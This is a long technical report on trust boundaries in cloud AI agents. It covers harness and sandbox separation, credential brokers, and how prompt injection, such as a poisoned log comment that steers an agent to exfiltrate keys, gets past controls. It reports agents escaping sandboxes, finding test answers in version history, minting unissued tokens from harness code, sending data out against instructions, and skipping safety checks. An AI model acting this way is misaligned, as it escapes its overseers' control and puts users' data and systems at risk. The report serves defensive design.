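# Trust boundaries in cloud-hosted AI agents: how they are drawn and what they trade away

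## What a cloud agent is made of and what a trust boundary is

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Agents fix bugs, run test suites, query company databases and answer customers. A cloud-hosted agent, or cloud agent, runs its loop and executes code on servers that a provider operates. A local agent runs its loop and its tools on the user's own machine, even if it calls its model over the internet.

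The same product often comes in both forms. OpenAI offers its coding agent Codex as a program for the developer's computer and as a hosted service, and Anthropic does the same with its own, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the loop and the tools are the same everywhere, and only the place where the code runs changes. Changing where the code runs also changes who can access which resources.

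The model only takes in text and produces text. To open a file or contact a server, it must write a request for the harness to carry out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all code that executes between model calls: the code that parses the model's requests, runs them, formats the results, assembles the next prompt, condenses old history, and reads and writes memory. Tools are the functions that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Some tools belong to outside services, which the harness reaches through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface standard for agent tools. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that the agent writes or launches. The session record is the running log of everything that happened, and credentials are the passwords,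 tokens and keys that open other systems.

| Part | In a cloud agent | In a local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's servers | Usually a provider's servers too |
| Harness | Provider's servers | User's machine |
| Tools | Provider's servers, plus outside services | User's machine, plus outside services |
| Sandbox | Container or virtual machine at the provider | Restricted process or virtual machine on the user's machine, often switched off |
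| Session record | Provider's storage | User's disk |
| Credentials | A vault at the provider, or the run's own environment | User's keychain, settings files and environment variables |

These parts do not deserve equal trust. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, an article for the hosting company Vercel, trust the harness as much as any other backend service, since its developers wrote it and deployed it in the usual way. The model's choices are less predictable because they depend on whatever text it has just read. The code the agent writes is the least predictable, because it can do anything its programming language allows.

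### Trust boundaries and their imitations

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, where a mechanism controls what may cross. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists as examples the lines between the public internet and a private network, between operating-system processes, and between virtual machines. A call that crosses such a line often needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which establishes whether the caller is allowed to make the request. Data may need to be checked at the line or kept out altogether. The idea comes from threat modelling, the practice of studying a design from the attacker's side before anyone builds it. According to Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, the term is missing from the 2002 edition of *Writing Secure Code* but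 is properly defined in the 2003 edition.

A trust boundary is explicit when the less trusted side cannot change the mechanism that enforces it. For example, a program inside a virtual machine has no access to the software outside that confines it. Shah and Kathrotia apply the same test to the harness. Because an agent can alter its files and long-term memory, they say the harness must keep current approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. An implicit boundary is one that people merely assume. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, which describe the flaws the company commits to fixing, list components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, including Windows Server Containers. These containers share one operating-system kernel, and Microsoft advises against using them to separate hostile customers.

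The easiest false trust boundary to spot is one that exists only on a diagram. Threat modellers mark trust boundaries with dashed red lines, but drawing one between an agent and a database doesn't protect the database if both run under the same account with the same password.

An instruction in a prompt is easier to mistake for a trust boundary, because the model often follows it. Developers who use Claude Code write standing instructions, many of them about security, in a file named CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 such files from public repositories and found that between 4% and 16% of the security rules in them matched a control already built into the product, depending on how close a match was required. Yan's extraction method caught only about two thirds of the eligible rules. "Never run npm publish" has a match, since a deny rule can block that command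 before it runs. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because the built-in controls can recognise commands and file paths but cannot check the contents of a commit for secrets, though a team can add its own scanner. Nothing in the file shows the developer which rules the software enforces. A rule without a control depends on the model obeying it, which may happen most of the time, but the study did not measure how often.

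Permission dialogs are closer to a real boundary, because the harness stops and waits for a person to agree. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Ubl and Arora add that once someone has approved a tool, no enforced boundary limits what it then does. A precedent is User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, an extra layer with known limits, and does not by default issue security updates for ways around it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask.

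### Prompt injection, ambient authority and blast radius

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how language models work. Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed it by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model does not separate instructions from other text in this way. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, whether the earlier ones came from the user or from a stranger's web page. David C therefore doubts that anyone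 will ever fully cure prompt injection. He likens the model to an "inherently confusable deputy", which an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks, and he tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

Training lowers the odds that an injection attack succeeds. Anthropic reports that on a public benchmark of these attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate rose to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted each time, and anyone who can write to a web page or a log can make that many attempts.

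The harm a successful injection does depends on the agent's ambient authority, which is the power a program has just because of where it runs, such as keys in its environment or an open network. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P) of its model, tools, execution environment and privileges. Risk arises when the agent has more privileges than its task needs and its tools can use the surplus, because every command the agent launches inherits it. Goel tested this with a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in four scenarios of ten runs each, with and without a remedy. Secrets in environment variables leaked in all ten runs, and in none after Goel cleaned the environment. The agent followed instructions planted in a repository file in nine of ten runs, and still did so in five with a content filter. Ten synthetic runs per scenario are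 too few to show how common such failures are in practice, but in these tests removing a power worked better than filtering the text that would misuse it.

Blast radius is the most damage a failure could do, given what the failed part can reach. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could cause. Better models and classifiers make failure less likely, but each new permission increases the blast radius unless a boundary limits it.

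Anthropic sorts failures by where the harm starts. User misuse is when a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or because they do not understand the command. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers use prompt injection and conventional attacks on the harness, the network proxy or the runtime. Defences inside the model have to recognise each of these threats, which all look different. A limit in the environment works without recognising them. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of the three cases.

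### A poisoned log

Ubl and Arora give an example in which a company's billing service is failing and someone asks an agent to find out why. The agent opens the service's log file. Among the genuine entries about timeouts and retries is a comment that looks like a notice from the operations team. According to the comment, the billing service has moved, and whoever is investigating should run a short diagnostic to check the connection. The diagnostic would send an outside server the files containing the private key this machine uses to log in to others and the credentials for the company's cloud account.

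An attacker can plant the comment without breaking in. Applications often copy the input that caused an error into the error message, so a stranger who sends a malformed request may control some of the text in the log. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2026) showed that outsiders with no account and no knowledge of the target's internals could place misleading text in operational records this way and steer IT-operations agents towards harmful repairs.

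Models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) put 32 such instructions into realistic cloud logs and gave them to debugging agents built on eight models, some of them already old at the time. The test harness intercepted every command, so none ran. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 53%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, although Sonnet issued other risky commands of its own in 19%. Telling the agents not to execute any fixes cut the rate to zero or close to it for most models, but left Llama's at 30%. Of the filters sold to catch injections, Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 instructions and Google's flagged none, yet both detected the same instructions once Shah removed the log formatting.

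Suppose the model complies, and the harness, secrets, files and generated code all share one security context, meaning one operating-system account, one set of files and one network connection. The model writes a small script and asks the harness to run it. The harness runs it, as it would any other script. The operating system starts the script under the harness's account, and the script opens the key file, which that account owns. The script then sends the keys to the outside server, which the open network allows. The attacker no longer needs the agent and can use the keys from anywhere until someone revokes them.

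The script can also read the harness's own tokens and the database passwords in its environment, delete or alter data, call any internal service that trusts this machine, and rewrite the session record that investigators would later consult. Every program here behaves as its makers intended. The failure comes from assuming that code running under the company's account does what the company intends.

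Anthropic's hosted agent service once had this kind of layout. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the session record, harness and sandbox shared one container, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to steal tokens. An attacker could then have used them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach of the generated code.

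Boundaries would not have made the model any less gullible. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model with no tools at all, which only reads security logs and reports on them. Planted text can still lead it to label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary, and so delay the people who rely on the report. The billing agent might likewise tell its user, wrongly, that the service has moved. Boundaries limit what such an error can touch, and the example calls for six of them:

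1. The harness needs separating from the code the agent runs. The script could read the harness's tokens and rewrite its records only because the two ran side by side.
2. That code needs separating from credentials. A diagnostic may have to call the billing service, but it does not have to hold the key; a credential broker outside the sandbox can add it to approved requests.
3. The sandbox needs separating from the network, since no honest diagnosis required a connection to a stranger's server.
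4. Each run needs separating from its host and its neighbours. On a provider's machines the same script might share hardware with other customers' work, and a flaw in the sandbox would expose them too.
5. One caller needs separating from another. A whole team may send requests to a single hosted agent, and if it answers all of them with the same powerful keys, its least trusted member can borrow the access of its most trusted one.
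6. The customer needs separating from the operator, the company that runs the servers. It stores the session record and often the keys, and it enforces most of the other separations, so a customer who relies on them is also relying on the operator's software and staff.

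## Separating the harness from the code the agent runs

The first of the six separations motivated by the poisoned log puts the harness on one computer and the code the agent runs on another. That code includes everything that runs because of the model's requests, such as shell commands, scripts the model writes, and the packages and programs those scripts launch. Either computer may be a virtual machine, as long as each has its own memory, processes and files. The two communicate through a narrow interface. The harness sends a command or a file operation, and the second computer, called the sandbox, returns a result, usually as text.

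OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, lists what belongs in the harness and what belongs in the sandbox. The harness runs the agent loop, calls the model, routes tool requests, and handles approvals, billing, audit logs and recovery after a failure. The sandbox holds the files, commands, installed packages and open network ports. OpenAI says running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts it in the same boundary as the code the model directs. If the harness and sandbox run on separate computers, a hostile script in the sandbox cannot open the harness's files or stop its processes, and can affect the harness only through the results it returns.

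### What each layout leaves exposed

Ubl and Arora rank four layouts from least to most secure. They also discuss a fifth, a single sandbox around everything, which developers often try first.

| Layout | What it protects | What generated code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No boundaries | Nothing | Read every key and file, alter the harness, and reach any service the machine can reach |
| Secret injection only | Credentials, against copying | Alter the harness, and misuse the credentials while it runs |
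| One sandbox around harness and code | The company's wider infrastructure | Steal the harness's credentials, or misuse them through a proxy if there is one |
| Harness and code on separate computers | The harness and its credentials | Steal any credential that someone places in its own sandbox |
| Separate computers plus secret injection | The harness and all credentials | Make unwanted calls with the credentials while it runs |

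A credential broker, here a network proxy, injects the secrets. A company can add one without rearranging anything else, and a thief can no longer copy a key and use it elsewhere.

The shared sandbox protects the company from the agent but leaves the harness exposed to the code the agent generates. In the billing example, a virtual machine around both the harness and the script would have kept the script away from the company's other servers, but the script could still have reached the harness's tokens.

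Separation also suits the two workloads, because the harness spends most of its time waiting for the model, while generated programs run in short bursts and each needs a clean machine. Vercel's advice to separate them matches its products, since it sells hosting for both, but Anthropic and Microsoft moved to the same layout after running into trouble with their own services.

### Managed Agents: from one container to three parts

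Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, originally ran the harness and the code the agent generated in a single container, which exposed tokens to that code. The harness could edit files directly, and Anthropic had no interfaces to design. But if a container failed, its session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held customer data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug the session. The harness also assumed that everything it worked on was in the same container, so customers who wanted the agent to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

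Anthropic then split the service into a session, a harness and a sandbox, joined by a few calls. The harness reaches the sandbox through `execute(name, input)`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns a string. The harness calls every other tool the same way, so it does not depend on what kind of machine runs the tool. `provision({resources})` builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The harness calls `emitEvent(id, event)` to add each event to the session, an append-only log in separate storage.

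If a sandbox crashes while running a command, the harness reports the error to the model as a failed tool call. If the model retries, a new sandbox can replace the old one. If the harness crashes, a new harness starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. The log already holds everything the new harness needs, so nothing inside the old one has to survive the crash.

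The redesign also shortened the time to first token, which is how long a session waits between accepting work and producing the first piece of its response. In the old layout, every session first waited for a container to start, copy the code repository and fetch pending events, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model can start work as soon as the harness has read the log, and the harness requests a sandbox only when the agent needs one. Anthropic measured a drop of about 60% in the median wait and more than 90% in the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, but it did not give absolute times. The gain came from skipping unnecessary startup work, so a service whose agents always run code immediately should expect a smaller improvement.

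Anthropic could have left the tokens in the container with narrower permissions. It judged that this would depend on a guess about what the model could not do with a limited token, and that the guess would become less reliable as models improved.

### Azure SRE Agent: from one machine to two environments

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft first put the agent's harness, model-written code, tools and credentials on one machine, a pattern it adopted from coding assistants. A developer usually watches a coding assistant as it works, but an agent that runs by itself has the same access without that supervision.

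The failure that most changed the design involved no attacker. In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was opening pull requests (proposed code changes). The harness was supposed to fetch credentials and decide how much authority the agent received, but its source code was on a filesystem the agent could read. The agent worked out the sign-in procedure from that code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. By completing the login, the researcher gave the agent a credential that the harness had never issued.

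In another test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images. It sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The picture was only a test image, but a customer's data could have left the same way.

Microsoft concluded that better checks on the same machine would not have helped, because the agent can read, change, stop or bypass a policy hook (a program that inspects each command before it runs) there. Microsoft therefore moved the agent's reasoning and orchestration into a trusted runtime, and gave each agent its own microVM for model-written code and tools. It chose microVMs over containers so that each agent would have its own operating-system kernel. A narrow interface connects the two environments. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely install packages, launch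 processes and inspect files. The software that creates the microVM, attaches tools, applies policy and obtains credentials runs elsewhere and shares no filesystem with it. Outbound connections, such as an attempt to send a picture to a stranger's service, fail unless a rule outside the microVM permits them.

After the separation, Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another execution channel, which bypassed the hooks. Separate machines also do not prevent bad decisions by an agent that is allowed to act. In one run, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory.

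### Three premises, and the weakest of them

The argument for running the harness and the agent's code on separate computers has three premises: generated code may be hostile, code can interfere with whatever controls it when the two share a filesystem, and the harness deserves the same trust as a company's other backend software.

The first premise holds even if generated code is rarely malicious. Microsoft points out that a command the model made up by mistake is no different, when it runs, from one an attacker planted. A script with no malicious code of its own may still install a package that a stranger wrote.

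A flaw in Claude Code supports the second premise, and shows that a sandbox is not enough if the harness and the code it runs still share a folder. On Linux, Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox while the harness stays outside, and both use the project folder. The sandbox protected one of the harness's settings files against changes, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, it failed to protect another if that file did not exist at startup. Sandboxed code could therefore create the file and put commands in it, which the harness would run with the user's full rights at the next start. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the advisory to 6 February. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. Running the harness and the code on separate computers removes the shared folder, but the flaw could return if a harness copies the workspace back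 and then reads its own settings from the copy.

One objection to the third premise, which is Ubl and Arora's, is that harnesses change quickly. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 coding harnesses, lists about 6,500 code changes for Google's Gemini CLI, which came out in June 2025. Model progress drives much of this. Anthropic once made its harness reset the conversation because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became useless. The code-editor company Cursor first had its harness check the agent's work after every task and force the agent to save and upload its changes, but later moved such logic into tools that the agent controls (Ma, *What we've learned building cloud agents*).

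An agent can change its own harness. This is a more serious difference from ordinary web services than the speed of change, since companies update those services many times a day and still trust them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives a hypothetical sequence in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change looks small, but together they remove most of the control. No release process reviews changes an agent makes to its harness during a run. Keeping the harness on a separate computer from the code the agent runs prevents these changes, provided the agent has no tool for editing the harness's configuration.

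A harness also reads a lot of text written by people its developers don't know. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists six kinds of untrusted input: the model's replies, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts a run when nobody is there. Joshi also checked his or her own desktop harness against 30 requirements, of which it met 11, failed 14, and was not tested on 5. The failed requirements included reading a shell command exactly before approving it, hiding login details from every tool, and marking outside text as data. Because this is one program rated by its own builder, the results can't be generalized to hosted services, but they do show that a developer can know about such weaknesses in detail and still not have fixed them.

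Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps across products. They looked for ten security mechanisms in each of the 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 of the 400 possible cases. Users have to turn on about half of these themselves. They then ran 23 coding tasks, with attacks planted in the working environment, on six harnesses all using the same model, GLM-5.2. Turning on automatic approval raised the attacks' success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, which explains why people turn it on. A cloud agent that runs overnight has nobody to approve its actions, so it cannot rely much on approval prompts. The benchmark tested controls inside the harness, but not a harness on a separate computer.

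The hardest objection to this separation is that anyone who can influence the model can use any power the model can trigger in the harness, no matter which computer the harness runs on. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Norm Hardy's 1988 observation about privileged programs that serve two masters and cannot keep the authority they get from each separate. The harness's two masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever web page or tool description the agent last read. Suppose a support agent's harness has a tool that returns any customer's records when given a customer number. Although the sandbox has no connection to the customer database, a planted instruction can lead the model to request records using another customer's number, and the harness will fetch them. Ubl and Arora would fix the customer in advance, so that the model has no number to choose.

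A company can trust the harness's code not to be malicious, as it trusts its other software, but it cannot trust the requests the model sends to the harness. It should check those requests as a public website checks requests from strangers. The company should also give the harness few powers. Managed Agents does this with credentials by keeping them in a separate service, so the harness never receives them.

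### The case for one sandbox around the whole agent

Some engineers share these doubts but conclude that if the harness deserves little more trust than the model, it should also be inside the sandbox, and something simpler outside should enforce the rules. An article from Red Hat argues that "we just can't trust the agent runtime" and asks for a distinct sandbox layer around it.

*How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how Browser Use, which runs millions of web-browsing agents, first kept the agent loop on its own servers and ran generated code in a separate sandbox. Cundric had no complaint about this design's security, but the loop shared a server with the company's public interface. Every software update therefore killed all the running agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the interface for everyone.

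Browser Use then moved each agent, including its loop, into its own microVM. A service outside the microVM, called the control plane, holds the credentials and the conversation history. The microVM receives only a session token, a session number and the control plane's address. To call the model, it sends the new messages to the control plane, which adds the earlier conversation from its database, attaches the real key, checks the spending limit and forwards the request. If the microVM fails, a new one can continue the same conversation. Cundric's rule is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". Each operation now needs an extra trip across the network, which Cundric considers negligible compared with the model's response time. The company also has three services to deploy instead of one. About six months later, Cundric reported in *How We Built Secure,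 Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the company had moved the microVMs to an Amazon service and kept the design.

This is good evidence that the layout can work at scale, but weak evidence that the loop had to go inside, because Browser Use could also have moved the loop to a separate server. Cursor did something similar. It runs the loop in Temporal, which saves the progress of long-running programs and resumes them after a failure, and runs the agent's commands on separate virtual machines. Ma says the move to Temporal raised the reliability of Cursor's cloud agents, which had often been about "one 9" (roughly 90%), to more than two 9s (99%).

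Running the loop on the same computer as the code it launches weakens security. Browser Use loads its agent software with administrator rights and then drops them, so the loop and the code it launches both run without privileges. A hostile script may then be able to tamper with the loop or send the control plane false messages that appear to come from it. The script would not obtain the company's model key, and the spending limit would cap the bill, but the stored conversation would no longer be a reliable record of what the agent did. A harness on another computer can at least keep a trustworthy record of the commands it sent.

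*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that no part of an agent inside the sandbox can have more privileges than its shell. If the agent needs to fetch web pages, every script it writes can fetch them too, without limit. With the harness outside, a fetching tool can have network access that the scripts lack. But these extra privileges also make the harness worth attacking. A planted instruction can still reach the fetching tool through the model, so running the harness outside is safer only if it checks each request well.

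Red Hat's July 2026 blueprint for agents on its cloud platform keeps the harness in the sandbox by default and adds a supervisor, which fetches the policy, sets the kernel's restrictions and then launches the harness. All traffic leaves through the supervisor's proxy. The blueprint also offers a shared service that runs the loops of many agents. This gives a company one place to enforce rules and one audit trail, and clients never hold the tools' credentials. Moving the loop out of the sandbox may reduce what a script can do, but a failure in the shared service can affect every agent at once.

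Moving the harness out of the sandbox also takes engineering work. In *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, Luzzardi describes what it took at Mendral, whose agent serves whole engineering teams. The company had to save the loop's progress at every step so that it would survive software updates. It could no longer use ready-made harnesses, which need their files on the same machine. It now keeps the agent's notes in a database and presents them to the model as ordinary files. Shell commands can't reach these notes because they run in the sandbox. Mendral tells the model not to use the shell for notes and scans its commands for attempts, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is completely reliable. The design lets Mendral suspend the sandbox while the model generates a response, and lets several engineers' sessions share one memory.

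Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp all released platforms that run the agent loop outside the sandbox within a few months. Browser Use's sandbox and Anthropic's Managed Agents both keep long-lived credentials and the stored history away from generated code, but Browser Use runs the loop inside the sandbox and Anthropic runs it outside. The choice depends on whether the agent needs tools with more power than its shell, how far a company trusts its own checks, and how many agents would share one harness.

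### Cowork's loop moves out of the virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has used both layouts. Its first version ran on the user's computer, with the loop and generated code inside one virtual machine. An Anthropic engineer who signs as Felix said this design was chosen because it gave Claude a separate computer to set up freely and provided hard guarantees at the boundary. Anthropic compares this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without restrictions. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so no part of the system could exempt a command.

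The layout was unreliable because Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine did not start, and Claude could not help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer, read files and use the web, but it cannot run shell commands or code.

Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network generated code can reach. That is true for generated code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop's own file operations, web requests and local plugins now run directly on the device, where a permission system inside the application limits them. A virtual machine used to enforce the boundary for those operations, which now depends on the harness checking them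 correctly.

By October 2026 most new Cowork sessions ran in the cloud, where Anthropic again puts the agent loop and generated code together in one temporary sandbox. A mandatory proxy outside the sandbox controls network access, and the tokens for users' connected services never enter the sandbox. Managed Agents instead separates the loop from generated code, but in both designs Anthropic keeps the most valuable credentials away from that code.

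## Using credentials without holding them

Wherever the harness runs, some program must send a credential to another system before the agent can push a code change, read a customer's invoice or restart a server. Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. But one program can initiate a request and another can attach the credential to it.

A program possesses a credential if it can read its value. It can use a credential if it can cause an authenticated request to be sent, whether or not it can read the value. A script that possesses a GitHub token can send it to a stranger for later use, as in the poisoned-log example. A script that can only use the token has to do any damage from inside the sandbox, through whatever program holds the token, and only until the run ends.

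Programmers have long relied on this difference. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI, is a program that keeps a person's private login keys and signs with them when other programs request it. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer, makes the SSH agent available inside the sandbox, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. Code there can request signatures but cannot read or copy the key.

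Narrowing a credential's scope (the requests it authorises) and shortening its lifetime are separate decisions from whether the agent holds it. They limit what a thief gains but don't prevent the theft. In September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in a software kit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the kit did not check package names strictly enough before installing them, so an attacker who controlled a name could run commands in the sandbox. BeyondTrust's researchers then read the temporary credentials of the role attached to that sandbox. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 closed the remaining gap. The virtual machine around the sandbox was never breached. The credentials were short-lived, but code in the sandbox could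 read them, and the harm depended on how many permissions the customer had given the role.

A credential can give code very broad permissions even if the code never holds it. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a proxy that lets sandboxed code call LangChain's API without holding a key. In one of the proxy's modes, the code inherits every permission the caller can delegate.

### Removing secrets the task does not need

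If a task does not need a credential, the simplest protection is to remove it. Goel's GPT-5.1 experiment, in which cleaning the environment stopped every leak, tested this remedy and three others, with ten runs of each scenario before the remedy and ten after. The agent had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and run pipelines (scripted series of build or deployment steps). A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it did not need, reading a secret or sending data out.

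| Scenario | Remedy | Unsafe runs, before → after | Runs that leaked a secret | Tasks completed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | Shorter list of allowed tools | 40% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36.4 s |
| Repository file contains planted instructions | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Cleaned environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +22.7 s |
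| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check on the script | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −207.9 s |

The content filter was the least effective because it had to judge what a piece of text was for. The planted instructions were in the same files that the agent needed for its task, and Goel explains that such instructions are hard to tell from legitimate content. A program can much more easily check whether a tool is on a list or a variable is set. The filter also added about 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying to work around the missing material, while the policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

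Ten runs per phase support only coarse conclusions. A remedy that still failed in a quarter of all runs would produce ten clean runs in a row about one time in eighteen. The fall from nine unsafe runs to five is weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the filter did nothing (Fisher's exact test). Only the two falls from ten unsafe runs to zero are clearly too large to be explained by chance.

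The third result was also close to guaranteed, since a script cannot print a variable that does not exist. The agent still completed every task without the secrets, which is more informative because it shows that the tasks never needed them. Some production systems have legitimate tasks that need broader authority, and Goel leaves those systems to future work. Their designers have to find a way to let the agent authenticate.

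### One git push, handled four ways

Suppose a hostile script is running in the same sandbox as the agent investigating the billing service. The agent has found the fault, written a fix and committed it to its copy of the code. To share the fix, someone or something must push the commit to GitHub, which accepts pushes only with a valid credential.

OpenAI's Codex cloud makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, each task begins with a setup script that has internet access and can read the secrets the customer has configured, for instance to download private packages. The agent then works offline by default, and a hostile script that first runs during this phase has no secrets to steal. In the workflow OpenAI describes, the agent finishes with a list of its changes and the user can open a pull request from them,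 so the agent needs no GitHub credential of its own.

This removal covers only values the customer entered as secrets. Ordinary environment variables remain readable for the whole task, so a token stored in one is not protected. OpenAI also tells customers how to carry ordinary variables into the agent's phase by writing them to a file. A setup script that saved a secret this way would probably undo the removal. Codex can keep the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares it, so the saved secret might be present in a colleague's task.

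Setup is the most exposed phase, because packages from the internet run in the same environment as the secrets. GitLab's agent platform has a similar weakness because its setup script runs before the sandbox takes effect and can read the login tokens of the user who started the job. GitLab therefore advises customers to require a security reviewer's approval for any change to the file that contains the script.

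While the sandbox starts, Anthropic's Managed Agents uses the repository's access token to copy the code, then adds the token to the git remote, the setting that tells git where to push. The agent can then run an ordinary push without handling the token. The hostile script can presumably also push to that repository, within the token's permissions. Anthropic says that generated code cannot reach the token, but does not say what prevents it. This matters because a common way to add a token to a git remote is to write it into the address, which git stores in a file that any program in the sandbox can usually read.

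For tools other than git, Managed Agents stores tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. The model's request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session, and the proxy fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service itself. The proxy is essential because a vault protects a key only while it is stored. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret copied from storage into the agent's environment is still exposed to the code the agent writes. OpenAI recommends a credential broker instead.

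Claude Code's cloud sessions use a broker for GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, git inside the session's virtual machine holds a limited stand-in credential. A proxy outside the machine checks this credential, swaps it for the user's GitHub token and forwards the request. The proxy also refuses pushes to any branch except the session's current one, and GitHub API requests reach only repositories attached to the session. The hostile script can therefore push to the agent's working branch but not to the company's main branch, even if the user's token would allow it.

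A program that looks for a GitHub token in the environment finds the word `proxy-injected`, which the proxy replaces with the real credential on outgoing GitHub requests. Users who supply their own token lose this protection, because the token enters the virtual machine unchanged. Credentials for other services are less protected. Connectors work through Anthropic's servers, but the cloud environments have no secrets store, and any command or other user of the same environment can read its variables. Anthropic tells customers not to put credentials in those variables.

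Azure SRE Agent limits the exchange to a single action. Git asks for a credential as usual and receives an opaque handle, a string that works only at Microsoft's proxy. For the billing fix, the handle works only once, only during the tool call that requested the push, and only for pushing the approved branch to that repository. The proxy checks these conditions and then adds a short-lived real credential to the outgoing request. If the hostile script copies the handle, it cannot use it on another repository or reuse it after the push.

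Microsoft did not think a list of approved addresses was enough to protect credentials, because the agent often has to reach the same places a thief would send a stolen one. For example, a script could publish a stolen token in a public note on GitHub. The script can't use the handle to publish that note, because the proxy won't exchange the handle for the credential on requests to any other GitHub path.

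Tighter rules take more work to build. To limit a push to one branch, a proxy has to parse git's push format, and each additional service needs its own rules. Brokers also work best when the credential appears in a predictable place in the request. They have more trouble with programs that check a key's format before they start, or that send the key in the request body instead of the header. For these cases, Docker has an experimental feature that gives the program a placeholder value, which the proxy replaces wherever it appears in requests to the chosen addresses.

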